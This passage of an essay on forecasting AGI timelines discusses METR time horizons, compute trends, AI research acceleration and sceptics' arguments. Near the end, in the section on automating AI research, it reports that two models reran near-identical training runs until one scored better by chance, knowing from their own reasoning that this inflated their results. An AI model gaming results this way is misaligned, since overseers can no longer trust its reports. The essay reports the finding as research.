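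Zhao also questions whether the start of a long task is as easy as the same work done alone. In four experiments, he asked two open reasoning models to complete either a certain number of steps or twice as many. Each time, the models did worse on the first half of the longer version than on the same steps in the shorter one, largely because the longer version gave them longer lists to read.

### What a 50% success rate means

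A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks at its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would include at least one success 98% of the time. In practice, repeated attempts help mostly on the tasks with mixed results.

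A 50% horizon is more useful to someone who can tell in advance which tasks the agent handles reliably. Others have to check every result, which is practical only where checking takes little effort.

### Recovering from mistakes

The simple formula assumes that every mistake is fatal. If an agent notices and repairs a share r of its mistakes before they do harm, the fatal error rate falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). With 99% accuracy per step and nine out of ten mistakes repaired, the 50% length rises from 69 steps to 693. Better recovery can therefore lengthen the tasks a model can finish as much as a tenfold cut in mistakes would, without any gain in accuracy per step.

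Agents recover from mistakes most easily when they get clear feedback, such as a failed test or an error message. METR's tasks provide more of this feedback than most work does, so progress on them may overstate progress elsewhere. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

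When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved before, but on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. Doing every later step correctly would not fix these mistakes. In November, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while those from a year earlier were clearly below it.

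Horizons also differ by field. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

### Paid projects and everyday work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on real freelance projects that someone paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

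Because a project counts only if the whole result is good enough, a modest fall in errors could produce much of this rise. If all projects were equally hard and failed at the first unrepaired mistake, going from 2.5% to 41.3% would require cutting such mistakes by about three-quarters. If the rating model applies, with projects as the opponents, the same rise would require a 27-fold increase in h. METR's doubling time implies a 12-fold increase over those 13 months, so the index alone can't show whether freelance work is progressing faster or slower than METR's tasks. Still, the index is stronger evidence of economic usefulness than a horizon on software tests, because the projects were real.

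Data from inside AI companies suggest shorter horizons. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, and failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models. An agent with a 27-hour horizon should complete about 90% of three-hour tasks, according to the rating formula. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that extrapolations of METR's trend give 80% horizons 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

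Naam derived the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the ratios depend on that conversion. Tasks that nobody could complete as requested may also explain part of the gap. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. In the rating model, this cuts its 80% horizon to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. But a fourfold effect leaves most of a 33-fold gap unexplained. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI also tried six models on its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of employees.

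### Finishing a task and learning a job

METR's human testers start without knowing the project, like a freelancer or a new hire. An employee who has worked on the same software for a year may finish a "two-hour" task much faster, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon may not be able to do what that employee does in a day. METR also excludes long series of separate problems, treating a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

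Much of a job consists of a series of short tasks. An accountant may handle hundreds of short cases a year, and becomes more valuable by remembering clients, learning from corrections and noticing when a rule no longer fits. A time horizon does not measure whether an agent handles the two-hundredth case better than the first. An agent could therefore have a horizon of weeks and still fall short of AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, because their definition includes the ability to store new memories.

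OpenAI describes a similar division of work. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to deploy systems.

An agent may not need to learn as people do if it can read a company's records before each task and keep good notes afterwards. GPT-6.2 Astra scored lower on ARC-AGI-3 when it had to rely on its own notes, which suggests that note-keeping is still a weakness.

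## From capability trends to a date for AGI

To turn a trend into a date, a forecaster needs a quantity to track, a growth rate and a level that would count as AGI. Researchers can measure the growth rate reasonably well, but nobody has measured the level, and different guesses move the date by years.

### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner tracks effective compute (compute times efficiency), and his calculation has a simple form:

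years to wait = orders of magnitude needed / orders of magnitude gained per year

Leopold Aschenbrenner estimates that GPT-4 had 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-2. If effective compute grew by one order of magnitude a year after GPT-4's release in March 2023, a second increase of that size would be complete between late 2027 and early 2029. He arrives at 2027 for AGI because he thinks growth could be somewhat faster and adds the gains from "unhobbling", his term for changes that let models use more of their existing abilities.

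The method assumes that equal multiples of effective compute bring equal gains in ability, and that one more such gain is enough for AGI. Neither assumption follows from a scaling law. OpenAI's pretraining loss stayed flat between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which is hard to reconcile with a thousandfold rise in effective compute. Capability scores still rose, largely through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which Aschenbrenner would count as unhobbling. So far, his forecast has been more accurate about the pace of progress than about its source.

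Effective compute is also hard to measure, because some methods help more in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and newer methods in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the new methods look about three times as efficient. At the 2025 scale, though, they might have been only 2.5 times as efficient. The rest of the gain depended on having more compute and would disappear if compute stopped growing. Davidson thinks the error is small in practice, since companies probably measure their gains every few months.

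### Text that passes for a person's

In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI tried to derive the threshold from a scaling law. Their "direct approach" estimates how low a model's loss must fall before a judge can no longer distinguish its text from a person's over a long passage, such as a scientific paper. A model that can write such papers could presumably do much of a scientist's work. They treat the compute needed to reach that loss as an upper limit on what is required, since a model might do good research long before it wrote exactly like a person.

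The part of the loss above the floor E equals the average evidence that each token of a person's text gives a perfect judge that a person wrote it. To reach odds of 20 to 1, the evidence has to add up to ln(20), or about 3:

tokens needed = s × ln(20) / (loss − E)

Here s is how many times more text a real judge needs than a perfect one. With the original constants, Chinchilla's loss is about 0.25 above the floor, so a perfect judge would need 12 tokens. The table gives the compute at which a judge would need 10,000 tokens, if developers split extra compute evenly between model size and text. The factor of 50 is invented.

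| Judge | Original Chinchilla constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect (s = 1) | 10⁴⁴ FLOP | 10³⁹ FLOP |
| Needs 50 times as much text (s = 50) | 10³² FLOP | 10²⁹ FLOP |

In the second row, two fits to the same experiments give answers that differ by almost three orders of magnitude, or more than five years at Aschenbrenner's rate of growth in training compute. The calculation requires a loss within 0.015 of the floor, but the two published estimates of the floor differ by 0.13.

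The method also accounts only for pretraining. GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, so the direct approach would place them equally far from AGI even though their capability scores differ by 22 points. And papers leave out most of the failed experiments behind them, so a model could learn to write convincing papers without learning to do the research.

### Extending a curve to a threshold

Most recent forecasts extend a measured capability instead. If the capability doubles at a steady rate, the calculation is:

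time to wait = doubling time × log₂(threshold / current value)

A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 74 times the 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026. Getting there takes 6.2 doublings, or 22 months at their doubling time of 3.6 months. Other doubling times and thresholds give these dates:

| Doubling time | One working month (167 hours) | One working year (2,000 hours) | Ten working years (20,000 hours) |
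|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | Late 2027 | Late 2028 | Late 2029 |
| 7 months | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Mid-2032 |
| 12 months | Mid-2029 | Early 2033 | Mid-2036 |

The doubling time matters more as the threshold rises. Making the threshold ten times longer adds one year in the first row and more than three in the last.

The starting point can matter as much. Naam compares a METR-style estimate of 26.7 hours for September 2026 with horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own work. His ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, though impossible tasks may account for part of the gap. Going from 12 minutes to one working year takes 13 doublings, which is four years at 3.6 months per doubling and thirteen years at 12 months. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict, so the fastest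 doubling time may not apply to such work.

A steady doubling time is also an assumption. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, models would reach a horizon of one working year in 17 months instead of 22, and a horizon of any length within three years. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted later results. On three measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and a shallower one for the rest. Several upward-bending curves did almost as well, but the long-range forecasts from these curves differ greatly.

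*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on an earlier version of METR's data, gives a median of three years to AGI, but predicts that growth will fall back from its tenfold yearly rate in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. A company can raise that share from 1% to 50% without a larger budget, but only once. METR's latest doubling time still implies tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026.

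Capability indices are harder to turn into dates because no score on them is defined as AGI. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in October, just behind the leaders. Nobody knows what score would mean a model could do a whole job. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models earned 65% of the available marks on 11 tasks from Epoch's own work. In Hong's later test, the two models at the top of the index were among those that fell short of Epoch's standard for employees.

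### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the strongest recent evidence for an early date. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been between March 2024 and October 2025.

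Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Estimates from other reasonable analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

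Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The result surprised some well-informed people. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

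Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must be helping researchers by far more than a factor of two. Suppose compute and better methods normally contribute half of progress each. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total, since ½ + 3 × ½ = 2. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, then:

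research output = √(labour × experimental compute)

If output grows with the square root of labour, tripling it with the same compute takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty with a range of four to nine, then raises her estimate to about ten because researchers use up the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve. Such reports can be badly wrong, as in a 2025 METR trial where experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The square-root formula is an assumption, and weighting labour and compute differently would change the result considerably.

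The date depends heavily on whether the acceleration feeds on itself. At a constant double speed, ten years of progress at the old rate would take five years. If the speed doubled again with every five years' worth of progress, it would take 2.7 years, and with every two years' worth, 17 months. Davidson expresses the condition as a ratio:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

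In the models he describes, automated research accelerates by itself if r is above 1 and runs into diminishing returns if r is below 1. In Cotra's simplest extrapolation, the acceleration compounds and leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts. Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead research by mid-2027 and that research will plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year.

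Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, warned in the Hinton Lectures in November of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, notes that he also gave a warning on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. The quoted warning implies that Christiano gives substantial probability to very capable systems by 2029, but it is not a forecast that AGI will arrive by then, because a high risk can be well below even odds. It is an expert's reading of much the same trends and shouldn't count as a separate measurement.

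### A second speed-up or a late first one

The blogger nostalgebraist has a less dramatic explanation for METR's finding. In a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, he points out that the slope of the Epoch index's frontier had already roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. That change came from OpenAI, whose models then led the field. The slope for Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025.

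OpenAI and Anthropic each had one acceleration, of about the same size. If AI assistance had added a second acceleration to the one from reasoning models, the frontier might now be moving four times as fast as it did before 2024. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may be the same effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, a year after OpenAI's. The lower figure METR reports for all developers fits this account, because METR's earlier comparison period already includes OpenAI's acceleration.

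But reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so it cannot directly explain why pretraining loss also seems to have fallen faster at both companies in 2026. METR based its judgement about AI's contribution partly on the redacted evidence. In 2027, Anthropic's scores should keep rising along a straight line at the new slope if the company merely adopted reasoning training late, but the line should bend upwards again if AI research assistance is compounding.

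Model size is a further complication. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) separates Anthropic's Opus models from its more capable Mythos family. A one-time jump with Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fits METR's data quite well.

A total can accelerate even when its parts do not, as with AI companies' revenue. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic's share increased, the combined growth rate moved towards Anthropic's.

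### The sceptics' record

In *AI Scaling Myths* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that scaling laws predict loss, not useful abilities, that high-quality text was running out, and that commercial pressure favoured smaller models. They saw virtually no chance that scaling alone would lead to AGI. They were largely right about the next two years of pretraining at OpenAI, until the loss fell steeply in 2026. Their central claim remains untested because no company relied on scaling alone. The claim also implies no limit on how quickly AI could progress through scaling and new methods together.

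Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that the age of scaling was giving way to another age of research, though with much bigger computers. He thought models generalised dramatically worse than people, and estimated that a system that learns like a person was 5 to 20 years away. OpenAI's later success with pretraining after two years of research fits his claim about a return to research. We can't infer from it whether the remaining research will take two years or twenty, and AI that speeds up research would shorten that time.

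For a 2025 report, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, most of them academics. 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. The question gave no deadline, and respondents may have disagreed about which approaches were current, so later progress can hardly prove their answer wrong.

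Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports on a 2023 survey in which almost 3,000 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 AI could do every job better and more cheaply than people. They also expected that AI might be able to download and fine-tune an open language model on its own as soon as 2028. In 2026, agents in one of Epoch AI's tests ran experiments on new ways to train a model further, although without internet access. The researchers were probably too cautious about fine-tuning, which is weak evidence that they were also too cautious about jobs.

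Patel made the most specific recent case against an imminent AGI in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Companies spend heavily on teaching models to use particular programs such as Excel. He argues that this effort is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that AGI isn't close if they won't. He gives the example of a biologist who has to judge whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that one could easily train a model to do that. Patel's answer is that a job contains hundreds of these small judgements, each specific to a laboratory or company, and nobody will build a training programme for every one.

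The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a company might teach a model common skills in advance so that each customer doesn't have to. Patel accepts this for widely used tools, but thinks most jobs depend more on local knowledge. A reader replied that good note-taking might work as a form of learning, and that faster research could shorten the 5 to 15 years still needed to 1 to 3.

Patel predicted that some company would release an early form of continual learning in 2026, and that matching people might take another 5 to 10 years. He expected AGI, which he defined as automating 95% of knowledge-work jobs, within a decade or two. Ou has since reported, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. That is the kind of early progress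 Patel expected, and it came quickly. Ten playthroughs of a game are still a much easier test than a year in a job where feedback is rare and the rules change.

*AI 2027* is a scenario from 2025 in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a few years. Events so far are either ahead of it or far behind, depending on which of its numbers one checks. Mowshowitz considers METR's figure for the speed-up at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario, while Naam calculates that the scenario implied 80% horizons 111 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work.

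### The part of research that models have not automated

For acceleration to compound, AI must take over more of the research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked them to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Owen and Bye compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method humans had recently invented in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen this method.

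Sol achieved at most 35% of the human method's gain. This fell to 15% after Owen and Bye allowed for slower training and excluded improvements outside the task. Fable 5's method did not help. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and they had identified in their internal reasoning that this would inflate their results. Newer models that had probably been trained on the original paper did better but still did not match its result, so they had difficulties besides finding the right idea.

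This was one invention and two main attempts, and Owen and Bye themselves describe progress as exceptionally fast. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies, and criticizes most tests of automated research for using narrow tasks with easily verified results.

These failures are consistent with METR's finding, because AI can speed up a research team by writing code and running experiments while people choose the ideas. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. If AI does 90% of the work a hundred times as fast and people do the other 10% at the old speed, the team works about nine times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would raise this only to ten. To go much faster, the team would have to automate the remaining tenth,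 which includes the kind of invention Owen and Bye tested.

### Compute, data, money and power

Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) that a company could train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, roughly 10,000 times GPT-4's compute. They expected electricity and chip production to be the tightest limits. A training run of that size would be enough for the lowest figure in the direct-approach table, but 10³² FLOP would require about 500 times as much compute.

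Money limits how long such growth can continue. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion today, compute grows 3.2-fold a year and the price of each operation falls by 30% a year. A run would cost about $56 billion after five years and $3.2 trillion after ten. Revenue growing eightfold a year could pay for these runs for several years, but that growth must slow too, because AI companies cannot earn more than the whole economy spends.

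Data could run short sooner for some skills than for others. Developers can generate many maths and programming problems with checkable answers, but they have far fewer records of how someone managed a difficult client over a year.

If compute stopped growing, all further progress would have to come from better methods. By Aschenbrenner's figures, this would halve the growth of effective compute, and five orders of magnitude would take ten years instead of five. Growth might slow even more, since researchers need compute for experiments, but faster AI-assisted research would counteract the slowdown. Forecasts based on scaling therefore put much of their probability on the next few years. If AGI has not arrived by the time growth in compute slows, the remaining wait could be much longer than today's trends suggest.

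### What each view of emergence implies for the date

If sudden jumps in ability are artefacts of the metric, AGI is easier to foresee but no further away, because scoring a model differently does not change what it can do. This would reduce only the chance that AGI arrives early and without warning.

If abilities do appear in sudden jumps, the range of possible dates for AGI widens in both directions. Suppose AGI requires five abilities that models lack, and each has a 50% chance of appearing by 2030. If they appear independently, the chance of having all five by then is 3%, but the chance of having at least one is 97%. If a single breakthrough would bring all five, both chances are 50%. Anyone worried about one dangerous ability should therefore take early surprises seriously, even though the last ability needed for a system that can do nearly everything may take a long time.

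If later training mostly brings out latent abilities, gains should be fast at first and then slow. Current measurements don't show how much remains to be brought out, so this view can't be used to predict when the slowdown would begin.

Pattern-matching would delay AGI by decades only if it put a lasting limit on models' generality. Models that need separate training for every kind of work could still automate one occupation after another, and would do so faster if AI built the training material. A lasting limit would have to persist despite more varied data, better methods, and tools that let models keep notes and check their work. If such a limit exists, scores should keep rising on tasks that developers train for while performance on unfamiliar work barely improves. Epoch AI found one possible sign of this in April 2026. Progress had accelerated on its three measures dominated by maths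 and programming, but not on WeirdML, which gives models five attempts at unusual machine-learning problems and no outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier results on that test, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.
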